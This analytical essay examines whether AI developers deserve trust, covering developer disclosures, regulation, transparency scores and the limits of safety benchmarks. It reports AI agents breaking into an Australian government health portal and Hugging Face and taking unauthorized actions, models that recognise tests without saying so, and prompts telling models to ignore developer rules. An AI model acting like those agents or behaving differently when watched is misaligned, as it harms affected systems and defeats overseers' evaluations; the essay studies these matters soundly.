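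The government was slow too. Its cybersecurity staff took until 15 September to confirm the flaw, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about the incident until nine days after OpenAI's email. Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI deserves some blame for waiting to disclose the break-in, but also some credit, because Australia might never have known about it if the company hadn't searched its records and reported what it found.

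In the other cases, the developers deserve varying amounts of credit for speaking up. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion before OpenAI announced its part in it, so OpenAI could hardly have hidden the attack, though it might have hidden its own responsibility for longer. Google disclosed its case only after a newspaper asked. Anthropic looked for incidents and announced what it found, which is the best evidence of candour among the five. But according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfigured test rather than of "misaligned goals", and later backed away from the letter.

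Developers have also published routine documents late or not at all. A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model on its tests, known risks and safeguards. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published the equivalent document about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying the model wasn't among its most advanced. Both companies had an argument, but people were using the models without this information.

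David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, including the one for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. He resigned that autumn, saying that the AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi writes that Robinson worries mostly about everyday carelessness rather than human extinction, and that attentive readers could already see serious problems in the Astra report. OpenAI was candid in publishing evidence of these problems, but they reflect badly on its competence.

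### Pauses and calls for regulation

Developers have also held models back. After its July disclosures, Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and paused the riskier parts of their training for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic was the second leading developer to reveal such a pause, after OpenAI. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship, after its own researchers raised safety concerns.

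On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced a further delay of at least six weeks to Anthropic's next model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes a delay to training, while *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delay to release. The accounts may differ because Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had recently postponed some releases and limited its own staff's use of a new model. More than 100 employees were to move from building models to safety and security work.

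A pause should improve people's opinion of a company less if a careless company would have been likely to pause too. After the attack on Hugging Face, even a careless developer had good reason to suspend risky tests, because another break-in could have brought lawsuits and frightened investors. The summer pauses are therefore weak evidence of good faith. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence because the company gave up revenue from a finished product, although regulators and journalists were watching.

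The November delay may have cost Anthropic's shareholders nothing. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it, and the company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. Other news may have moved the price, and Anthropic couldn't have been sure of the reaction beforehand. But if investors reward caution, people can learn less about a company's motives from a pause, and more about its incentives. They can still rely on the company as long as caution stays profitable, just as the employees in Potter's example can rely on a boss who fears the law.

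The delay also shows that Anthropic still paused some work after abandoning its pledge to do so. In February it dropped the pledge, and by the end of November it had paused some of its work at least twice. But without the pledge, outsiders lost a public standard for judging whether the company paused when it should have.

Both companies say that governments should make rules for them. OpenAI argued in June that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators working inside each company. It would also limit how fast developers could use AI to build more powerful AI. Anthropic says it will try a small part of this itself by waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to develop the next. Amodei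 proposes that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

A company that wanted to behave badly would have little reason to ask for strict rules that bind it, but it might ask for weak rules or ones that hurt its rivals more. In November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, organised a statement accusing Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". The statement now has more than 1,000 signatories, according to the center's *AISN #86*, but their number adds little to the evidence because few of them can have seen the lobbying themselves. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the center also alleges Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight.

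In the companies' defence, an Anthropic spokesperson told reporters that Anthropic had called for regulation for years, and an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's pause in training. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reports both statements. In the same article, Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, argues that talk of future catastrophe distracts from harms that AI already does, for example in war. Amodei has also listed decisions that cost Anthropic money, such as delaying a powerful model and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. thezvi accepts that these decisions were costly and doubts that any was a scheme, but thinks that circumstances forced several of them.

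A company can say it supports regulation in general without committing to anything. Comparing, clause by clause, what each developer asked legislators to add to a bill or remove from it would give better evidence of which rules that developer supports.

### Investigations and lawsuits

Almost everything known about these incidents comes from the developers, who decided what to look for and what to publish. Investigators with legal powers can demand what the developers haven't published. On 30 September the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs* reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face case.

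By mid-October the FTC had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. It wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as some marketing material, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Investigators could use these to compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew. The FTC hadn't said whether it had found any violation, according to Keith (2026) in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*.

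The allegations in the lawsuits are also unproven. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it misled people about ChatGPT's safety and exposed children to harm, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). Arizona argues that commercial priorities have displaced the company's public mission. OpenAI replied that it had introduced protections for different ages and would keep improving them. Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on 23 October, according to Brewer's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* (2026). On 12 November, four advocacy groups sued five developers over the risk of losing control of AI. For now, the suits show that the plaintiffs distrust the companies. They may produce evidence about whether that distrust is justified if they reach the stage where the companies must hand over internal documents.

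### From the record to distrust

The case for distrusting developers on their record goes roughly like this:

1. Developers have withdrawn promises that became expensive, or made promises that nobody could check.
2. They have lost control of their own agents and sometimes taken weeks to notice.
3. They have told the people affected late, or after somebody else had found out.
4. The pressures behind this conduct, above all competition, haven't gone away.
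5. So people should expect more of the same, and expecting failure or harm is what distrust means.

The first premise rests on a handful of cases that are well known because they went badly, while kept promises are rarely reported. Wang and colleagues came closest to a full count, and there the largest developers did fairly well. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. An average of 74% is far from perfect, but it suggests that these six companies don't ignore what they sign.

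Developers also behave differently from one another, so Google's silence until a newspaper called is no reason to think that Anthropic would have stayed silent. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, graded eight companies on safety. The grades included C+ for OpenAI and Anthropic, C for Google DeepMind, D for Meta and xAI, and D− for Alibaba Cloud, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A safety report card ranks AI company efforts to protect humanity* (2025). Distrusting them all equally ignores real differences, although a top grade of C+ gives little reason to trust any of them very far.

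Differences in how much developers disclose also distort the record. If one developer had 10 incidents and reported 8, while another had 30 and reported 3, the public would see the first as worse, even though it was more careful and more honest. Companies will learn to disclose less if people punish them for what they disclose.

Ecologists face a similar problem when they count fish they can't see, and their method would work here in principle. Suppose outsiders discover ten incidents by themselves, and the developer had already reported eight of them. The developer has then probably reported about 80% of its other incidents too, provided that outsiders aren't especially likely to find the ones it would have reported anyway. For 2026, outsiders knew first about perhaps two incidents, at Hugging Face and Google, which is far too few for an estimate. But by the same reasoning, an incident that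 a company reports before anybody asks should count less against it than one that a victim or a journalist uncovers.

The fourth premise is the strongest, because developers assert it themselves. Anthropic gave competition as its reason for dropping the pledge. Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that Jacob Coxon, who did research at both Anthropic and OpenAI and resigned in September, says the two companies care more about beating each other than about safety. The FTC's inquiry and the lawsuits put pressure on developers to be careful, and may make carelessness more expensive than it was in June.

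How far the conclusion applies depends on what people are trusting developers to do. The record gives good reason not to rely on a developer's unenforced promise to stop while its rivals continue, since Anthropic now declines to make one. It also gives some reason to doubt that a developer will quickly tell people when its agents have harmed them. It provides almost no evidence about whether a chatbot will explain a tax form correctly.

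The record may also have little to do with the distrust that pollsters measure. Americans' confidence in AI companies was already low in Pew's survey of February 2026, before Anthropic dropped its pledge and before any of the break-ins. In Navigator's polls, opinion of AI improved slightly between September and October, just after the worst run of disclosures. Most people have probably never heard of Hugging Face. Their distrust may be correct, but justified trust has to respond to what the companies do, and their distrust doesn't meet that standard if it would be the same whatever the companies did.

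## What developers publish: disclosures and transparency scores

What a developer does can affect people's trust only if they, or someone they listen to, can find out about it. Courts, leakers and victims reveal some of it, but most of what outsiders know about a model comes from the company that made it.

A developer could publish information about every stage of a model's life. It could say what material it trained the model on, how it treated the people who wrote or labelled some of that material, and how much computing power and money it spent. It could also report its test results and the safeguards it added. After release, it could say who uses the model and for what, how often it enforces its rules, and what has gone wrong. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic described misuse it had disrupted, including a system in Mali for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards.

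Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, give this example and argue that a report is useful only if it helps a particular reader decide something. Investors want to know about financial risks, governments about effects on society, and researchers about the model itself. A test score that helps a researcher may mean nothing to an investor. (Both writers have a stake in the subject. Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, which has drafted recommendations on what companies should disclose, and the Partnership is a client of Allison-Hope's.) A developer can also disclose information privately to a regulator or a customer. That protects its secrets, but the public then has to rely on whoever received the information.

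### How the transparency index works

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have scored developers' openness since *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023). The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies as follows.

1. They wrote 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects afterwards.
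2. They chose the companies and one flagship model for each.
3. They asked the companies to report on themselves. Seven did. The researchers wrote reports on the other six from public sources, with help from an AI agent.
4. Two researchers separately gave each answer one point or none. They agreed on 89% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion.
5. They showed each company its score. Companies could object or publish more, which raised the average by almost 10 points.
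6. They added up the points to get a score out of 100.

Every point counts the same, so a company gets as much credit for publishing a chart of who works on the model as for publishing the results of tests for dangerous behaviour. It gets the point whether those results are alarming or reassuring. IBM's score of 95 therefore shows that the company is open, but not whether its model is safe.

Companies can earn some points with very little openness. Since 2025, they have been able to do so by saying that they lack the information and naming whoever has it. IBM and Writer, a firm that sells AI to businesses, had the two highest scores on usage data, yet both told the researchers that their customers don't give them key information about how much people use their models and for what.

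### Three years of scores

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies or groups scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest | Meta, 54 | BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow (joint entry), 85 | IBM, 95 |
| Lowest | Amazon, 12 | Adept, 33 | Midjourney and xAI, 14 |
| Training data | 20% | 34% | 31% on how companies obtain it, 15% on what it contains |
| Computing power | 17% | 51% | 26% |
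| Impact after release | 11% | 15% | 29% |

The large rise in 2024 followed a change of method. In 2023 the researchers had searched for public information themselves. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked the companies to fill in reports, which the researchers then published. On average, companies revealed something new on about 17 of the 100 questions. Without these disclosures, which the researchers had to request, the average score would have been about 44.

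Companies were less willing to submit transparency reports in 2025 than in 2024. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies asked in 2024 agreed to submit one, compared with 30% in 2025. The seven companies that submitted reports in 2025 had an average transparency score of 54, and the other six averaged 25. Part of that gap exists because companies have information about themselves that outsiders can't find. But the companies that submitted reports also did better on six questions that anyone could answer from public material, so the companies that declined were probably less open as well.

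Much of the 17-point fall in 2025, which gave Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) its title, comes from a change in which companies were scored. The nine companies scored in both years averaged 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a drop of 6 points. Of those nine, IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while the other seven lost about 15 each on average. Mistral fell from 55 to 18 and Meta from 60 to 31.

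The questions changed too. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers deliberately made several of the others stricter. For example, a company could earn a point in 2024 with any clear description of several things its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. A company could therefore lose points while publishing as much as before. The apparent improvement on impact is just as doubtful, because the 2025 questions cover which products and customers use a model, while the old ones covered which people and industries it affected.

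Better evidence of a decline comes from companies that stopped disclosing information they used to disclose. OpenAI named Microsoft as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but didn't name a supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. There are few such cases, but changes in the scoring can't explain them.

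### System cards as evidence

System cards and similar documents are most informative about what a model can do. In 2025, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out, and only three published evidence that their safeguards worked. Only IBM gave outsiders enough code and detail to repeat its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how many of its test questions were also in the training data, where the model might have learned the answers.

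The record on the White House commitments was similarly lopsided, and the same commercial motive may explain both. Wan and colleagues add that publishing a list of a model's dangers might help someone sue the developer.

OpenAI's 2025 system card for its model o3 shows how much a reader can learn from a typical safety claim. OpenAI wrote that the model "can refuse to invoke the image generation tool" if a request might break the company's rules.

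- **What she can check:** whether the model ever refuses. She can ask for a forbidden picture, and a single refusal makes the sentence true.
- **What she can't check:** how often it refuses across all the forbidden requests that people make, or how many harmless ones it turns down. OpenAI gave no rate, and she sees only her own attempts.
- **What she must take on faith:** that the model she is using behaves like the one OpenAI tested, and that OpenAI does something about the cases in which it fails to refuse.

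The claim is almost certainly true, but it would also be true of a model that refused only one forbidden request in a hundred. OpenAI said more about enforcement in its earlier card for GPT-4, which described a mix of human reviewers and automated systems, and penalties ranging from warnings to bans.

IBM's claims are easier to test. It reported a score for each of several kinds of harm, such as 0.86 for violence and 0.81 for leaking personal information, where higher is better. Anyone with the right skills can download the model and repeat the test to check these scores, though they would still have to judge whether it covers the harms they care about. The scores that Wan and colleagues quote are for Granite 3.0, but the index assessed Granite 3.3, so anyone relying on them would first have to repeat the test on the newer model.

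Readers can sometimes check whether a company's figures are consistent. Meta estimated that training Llama 4 caused 1,999 tons of greenhouse gas emissions, and reported 7.38 million hours of use on chips rated at 700 watts. Those hours would take about 5.2 million kilowatt-hours of electricity, which implies 387 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, close to the American average. The estimate is therefore plausible if the hours are right, but Meta is the reader's only source for the hours.

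### Companies that use the models

Many people use foundation models through products made by companies other than the developer, so they also depend on what those companies disclose. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* checked in August 2026 whether 1,002 of the largest US-based companies disclosed anything on nine subjects, from data protection to the effect of AI on jobs. Nearly half (498) disclosed nothing on any of them, and only Salesforce covered all nine.

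The most common disclosure was that the board oversees AI, which 26% of companies reported. For 119 companies, it was the only disclosure. Only 14% had published a policy or principles that mentioned keeping humans in charge, and 10% had published one that addressed preventing harm, deception or manipulation. Companies got credit for stating a policy, so these figures don't show whether they follow it. Just Capital suggests that poor disclosure isn't helping to ease public worry about AI, but it didn't test whether better disclosure would. It also offers companies a product that compares their disclosures with those of their rivals.

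### What the law requires

Until recently, developers could choose whether to publish almost any of this. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, apply to the largest developers of the most powerful models. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, with penalties from August 2026.

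| Law | What developers must publish | What they must tell officials or customers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A plan for managing catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model | Serious safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act | A plan for managing severe risks | Serious safety incidents, within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | A summary of the training data | Technical documentation and, for models that pose systemic risks, serious incidents |

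The American laws focus on disasters and leave out much of what the index covers, such as the pay of data workers. The EU requires broader disclosure, but most of the information goes to regulators and to firms that build on the models. The main exception is the public summary of training data, one of the subjects developers have been most secretive about.

One way for developers to comply with the EU's rules is to follow a code of practice that independent experts drafted. Seven of the 13 companies in the 2025 index had signed the whole code, xAI had signed part of it, and Meta had refused to sign. The code only encourages signatories to consider making their documents public. Signatories scored 11 points higher on average than the other companies, but the code can't explain much of the difference because it came out midway through the scoring.

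The United States has no federal equivalent. FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models* describes a House bill under which the Federal Trade Commission would set disclosure rules for foundation models. Don Beyer, one of its sponsors, said the bill would help users decide whether to trust a model for particular purposes.

### Does transparency lead to justified trust?

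Beyer's hope is common. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a "trust but verify" approach and argues that greater transparency can improve accountability, competition and public trust. Agreement among experts is weaker evidence here than it may look, because Rishi Bommasani leads the transparency index, was a lead writer of the California report and helped draft the EU code.

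More transparent developers don't seem to be more popular. In the Veleonis poll, American voters liked Google and Amazon and disliked Anthropic, although Anthropic had the highest transparency score of the three. Presumably few voters knew the scores. It matters more whether what developers publish gives people good reason to trust them, even if most people haven't noticed it yet.

Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures that publishing information is different from communicating it. People can be given more documents than they can sort or assess. Even experts have trouble finding what AI companies have published, so ordinary users have little chance. Wan and colleagues spent weeks working through a checklist of 100 questions about each of the six companies that hadn't submitted reports. For each company, their AI agent then found relevant material they had missed on about 13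 of the questions.

But most people don't need to read the documents if experts read them on their behalf, as Knowles and Richards proposed. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, includes a checklist, based on the EU code, for judging a model's documentation. An official who uses it to reject a poorly documented model protects even citizens who don't know such documentation exists. O'Neill's objection still applies to the citizens' own trust, which has to depend on the official.

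Selective disclosure is a problem even for expert readers. Suppose that a safe model passes any given safety test 90% of the time and an unsafe one 50% of the time, with each result independent of the others. A developer runs ten tests and publishes three passes. Nearly all safe models would pass at least three of the ten, but so would about 95% of unsafe ones. A reader who initially gave the model a 50% chance of being safe should therefore raise her estimate to only 51%. If someone else had chosen the three tests in advance, 73% of safe models and 12.5% of unsafe ones would have passed them all, so the same three passes should raise her estimate to 85%. Real test results aren't independent, but the reason for fixing the questions in advance still holds. When every developer has to answer the same questions, a reader can see which ones a developer left blank, even though she can't see which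 other tests it ran and didn't publish.

Developers reply that they can't answer everything. Google told the researchers that details of its training data could help people poison the data, and that exact figures for computing power could reveal trade secrets and help attackers reverse-engineer its model. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 questions with the same sentence about protecting its competitive advantage and intellectual property. Wan and colleagues point out that lawsuits give companies another reason to keep quiet about training data. Anthropic had settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion.

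Some of these concerns are reasonable, but they don't justify this much secrecy. Anthropic and Google described how they protect their models from theft, which sounds at least as sensitive as many of the subjects they refused to discuss. IBM answered all 34 questions about how it built its model, including the cost, which it put at about $10 million. It probably had less to lose than the leading developers, because its flagship is a small model and openness helps it win business customers. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 on the index, compared with 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Business customers know enough to ask about a model's training data, and they have enough buying power to make developers answer.

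SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, as long as they describe what kind of information they removed and why. Readers can then see where the gaps are, but only someone with access to the full document can check whether the stated reasons are true.

The best argument for compulsory disclosure is that investigators can hold a company to what it publishes. A company can commit fraud by making a false statement, but rarely by staying silent. A former employee can contradict a published claim, and an investigator with a subpoena can compare it with the staff's internal messages. This makes the claim more credible, even to people who never read it, provided that companies that lie run a real risk of being exposed and punished.

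SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The fines apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so each fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Bad publicity and lawsuits from investors probably deter these developers more. The threat of punishment also gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer statements that can hardly be false, like the one in the o3 card. Legislators who want liability to make disclosures more reliable should therefore also specify what developers must disclose, such as the share of forbidden requests that the model refused on a named test.

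## What tests of a model can and cannot show

A developer decides what to publish about its model, but anyone with an account can question the model directly. Testers who do this systematically don't have to take the developer's word for the results, though they first have to decide what to test for.

A model that deserved trust for most of what people use it for would have at least the six properties in the table below. The 2023 framework for managing AI risks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the 2019 guidelines from the European Commission's expert group list many of the same properties.

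| What the model would do | Closest item in NIST's list | Closest item in the EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Be accurate, and signal doubt when it may be wrong | Valid and reliable | Technical robustness and safety |
| Resist people who try to misuse it | Secure and resilient | Technical robustness and safety |
| Protect private data | Privacy-enhanced | Privacy and data governance |
| Treat people fairly | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
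| Stay within the scope its user has authorised | Safe | Human agency and oversight |
| Behave the same when nobody is watching | None | None |

Both official lists also include transparency and accountability, and the EU adds the well-being of society and the environment. These depend heavily on the organisation, so a tester can't establish them by questioning the model. Neither list has a separate item for behaving the same when unobserved, perhaps because few systems in 2019 or early 2023 could tell when they were being observed. *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024) lists seven categories, including a separate one for resistance to misuse, but also leaves this property out. Tests of the other five properties depend on it, because a model that protected private data only during tests would pass every privacy test.

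### From a property to a score

Testers can measure fairness and privacy only indirectly, by writing prompts, choosing a way to grade the responses, and combining the grades into a number. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential attempt, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for eight properties, including privacy, fairness and toxicity (a tendency to produce rude or hateful text).

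To measure toxicity, the researchers took about 1,200 harmless text openings and about 1,200 that tend to provoke offensive continuations. They had each model continue every opening 25 times, and an automated tool rated the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. They defined "toxicity probability" as the share of openings for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more. They ran the test with ordinary instructions, and again with instructions to ignore the developer's rules and be offensive.

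| Model | Ordinary instructions, harmless openings | Ordinary instructions, provoking openings | Hostile instructions, harmless openings | Hostile instructions, provoking openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.2% | 32% | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-4 | 0.3% | 31% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4's 31% is the share of openings that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. The share of all continuations that were toxic could be anywhere from about 1%, if each of those openings produced only one toxic continuation, to 31%, if all 25 were toxic. Counting the worst of 25 attempts makes sense for a developer looking for problems, but a user who wants to know how often she will see abuse could easily misread the result.

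GPT-4 was slightly better than GPT-3.5 under ordinary instructions and slightly worse under hostile ones. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern for stereotypes and some kinds of private information, and suggest that GPT-4 was easier to mislead because it followed instructions more precisely. Which model is more trustworthy therefore depends on whether the instructions are hostile.

Some of the grading is debatable. GPT-4 generally rejected the statement "Homosexuals have HIV" but frequently agreed with "Women have HIV", and the researchers counted the agreement as bias. But each statement is true of some people and false as a generalisation, so a model might agree with the second because it interpreted it as "Some women have HIV".

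Both models gave out real email addresses from the archive of Enron, a bankrupt energy company. The archive was probably in their training data. One such response proves that a model can leak an address, a possibility that even a thousand clean responses wouldn't rule out.

Later suites covered more models. According to the review *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2024), TrustLLM (2024) defined eight dimensions of trustworthiness and tested 16 models on six of them, using more than 30 datasets. It didn't test transparency or accountability. More useful models tended to score higher on trustworthiness, but *TrustLDM* (2026) cites work by Mo and colleagues in which stronger general abilities didn't necessarily bring greater trustworthiness.

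Researchers often use a single dataset to measure a whole property. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026) uses the 817 questions of TruthfulQA to measure factual accuracy, and one dataset each for resistance to attack and social bias. A model that answers general questions accurately may be less accurate on a specialised subject. The same paper reports that Dahl and colleagues found general-purpose models inventing facts in 58% to 88% of their answers to checkable questions about US case law. Newer models probably do much better, but a lawyer would still need a test on case law.

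Specialised tests have the same problems with grading. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) tests 12 models on mental health and uses another model, GPT-4.1, to grade them. Automated grading makes large tests affordable, but the grader may share the blind spots of the models it grades, and two of the 12 come from the same developer as the grader. The researchers also removed randomness from the models' responses, which makes the test easier to repeat. But chatbots normally answer with some randomness, so a user may get a response that the test never produced.

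### What an overall score hides

In *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025) introduced TrustGen, which generates new test cases so that models can't have memorised the answers. They gave 19 language models a score out of 100 on each of seven properties, then averaged each model's scores. The models are now old, but the scores of four of them show what an average can hide.

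| Model | Truthfulness | Safety | Robustness | Ethics | Advanced AI risk | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 65.5 | 96.1 | 93.0 | 69.5 | 85.6 | 82.8 |
| GPT-4o | 64.0 | 93.7 | 99.0 | 78.5 | 82.8 | 82.6 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 68.2 | 88.5 | 98.4 | 79.3 | 58.5 | 79.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.7 | 94.4 | 99.4 | 78.5 | 55.7 | 78.6 |

OpenAI's o1-mini and GPT-4o have almost the same average score but differ by nine points on ethics. GLM-4-Plus, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, had the highest truthfulness score of all 19 models but ranked twelfth overall.

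The averages may also be wrong. The table leaves out fairness and privacy because 16 of the 19 models have the same published score for both, which looks like a copying error. If GPT-4o's true privacy score were ten points higher or lower than the published one, its average would change by 1.4 points, far more than the gap between GPT-4o and o1-mini.

Even an accurate average of a model's scores would mislead when the properties being averaged conflict. A model that refused every request would score perfectly on preventing misuse but would be useless. Huang and colleagues found models that were too cautious with harmless questions. In DecodingTrust, GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on balanced data but less fair on unbalanced data. Anyone who averages accuracy and fairness has decided how much unfairness to accept for an extra point of accuracy. A bank that screens loan applications shouldn't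 accept the same trade-off as a student who wants help with chemistry. The bank would do better to set a minimum for each property it cares about and reject any model that falls short on one.

### No failures in 10,000 tests

Imagine now a well-designed test with 10,000 independent cases and a model that passes them all. How often might it still fail? If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The highest rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one at which that chance falls to 5%:

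(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a model passes all 10,000 tests, we can say with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is no higher than about 0.03%. At any higher rate, it would pass every test less than one time in 20. A model that handled 1.2 billion requests a week could therefore pass all 10,000 tests and still fail about 360,000 times a week.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate, at 95% confidence | Failures this allows in 1.2 billion requests |
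|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.6 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 360,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3,600 |
| 3.6 billion | 0.00000008% | 1 |

The last row would take as many tests as there are real requests in three weeks. The true failure rate may be far below these limits, or even zero, but a set of tests with no failures can't establish that. Whether the uncertainty is tolerable depends on the kind of failure, since 360,000 failures a week would be a nuisance if they were misspelled names but a disaster if they gave people dangerous doses of a medicine.

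Tests usually support weaker conclusions than their number of cases suggests, because the cases aren't independent. A tester might write 100 prompts, have a computer rephrase each one 100 times, and find no failures in the resulting 10,000 cases. If the model treats all versions of a prompt alike, she has learned about as much as she would have from 100 cases, and the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3% rather than 0.03%.

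The calculation also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of what people will ask, which they seldom are. *XTRUST* (2024), which tested models in several languages, observed that earlier research on trustworthiness had focused mainly on English. People also hold long conversations, upload strange documents and give the model instructions that no tester thought of. Changing only the instructions raised GPT-4's toxicity result from 0.3% to 100%. A developer may also update the model after the test, and *From Interpretability to Control* (2026) describes the big trustworthiness benchmarks as snapshots in time.

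Attackers make this worse because they don't ask at random. Someone who finds one request that defeats a model's safeguards can reuse it and share it with others, even if such requests were rare in the test. Testers can partly compensate by choosing cases harder than ordinary use, as DecodingTrust did, but they have to guess which cases are harder.

### Broken and memorised tests

Some tests don't measure what their designers intended. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix faults in real software, and developers widely used it to show how well their models write code. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* called the test increasingly contaminated, meaning that its problems or solutions had appeared in models' training data. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. It later audited that test too, and *Separating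 signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the test's tasks came from real projects and that some were too strict, too vague or misleading. The ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

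Tasks that reject correct solutions make a model look less able than it is, while memorised or copied solutions make it look more able. Suppose that 30% of tasks reject every correct solution. A perfect programmer would then score 70%. A model that scored 80% would have passed at least a third of the flawed tasks without a correct solution, so a score that high would be grounds for suspicion.

Coding ability isn't on the list of trustworthy properties, but OpenAI uses coding test results to decide what precautions a model needs. For this purpose, underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it, because a developer may release a capable model with safeguards meant for a weaker one. OpenAI deserves credit for auditing both tests and publishing the results, but developers and outsiders had already relied for some time on scores that were partly wrong.

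### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises it is being tested can behave differently than it normally would, just as drivers slow down when they see a speed camera. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports earlier work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 identified tests of its conduct and often understood their exact purpose.

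Evaluators usually look for evaluation awareness by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this may be a test", but this method can fail badly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. When asked afterwards whether an interaction had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5% of tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, recognised 45.5%. But the share of tests in which the model mentioned being tested without prompting fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anyone who counted only these spontaneous remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

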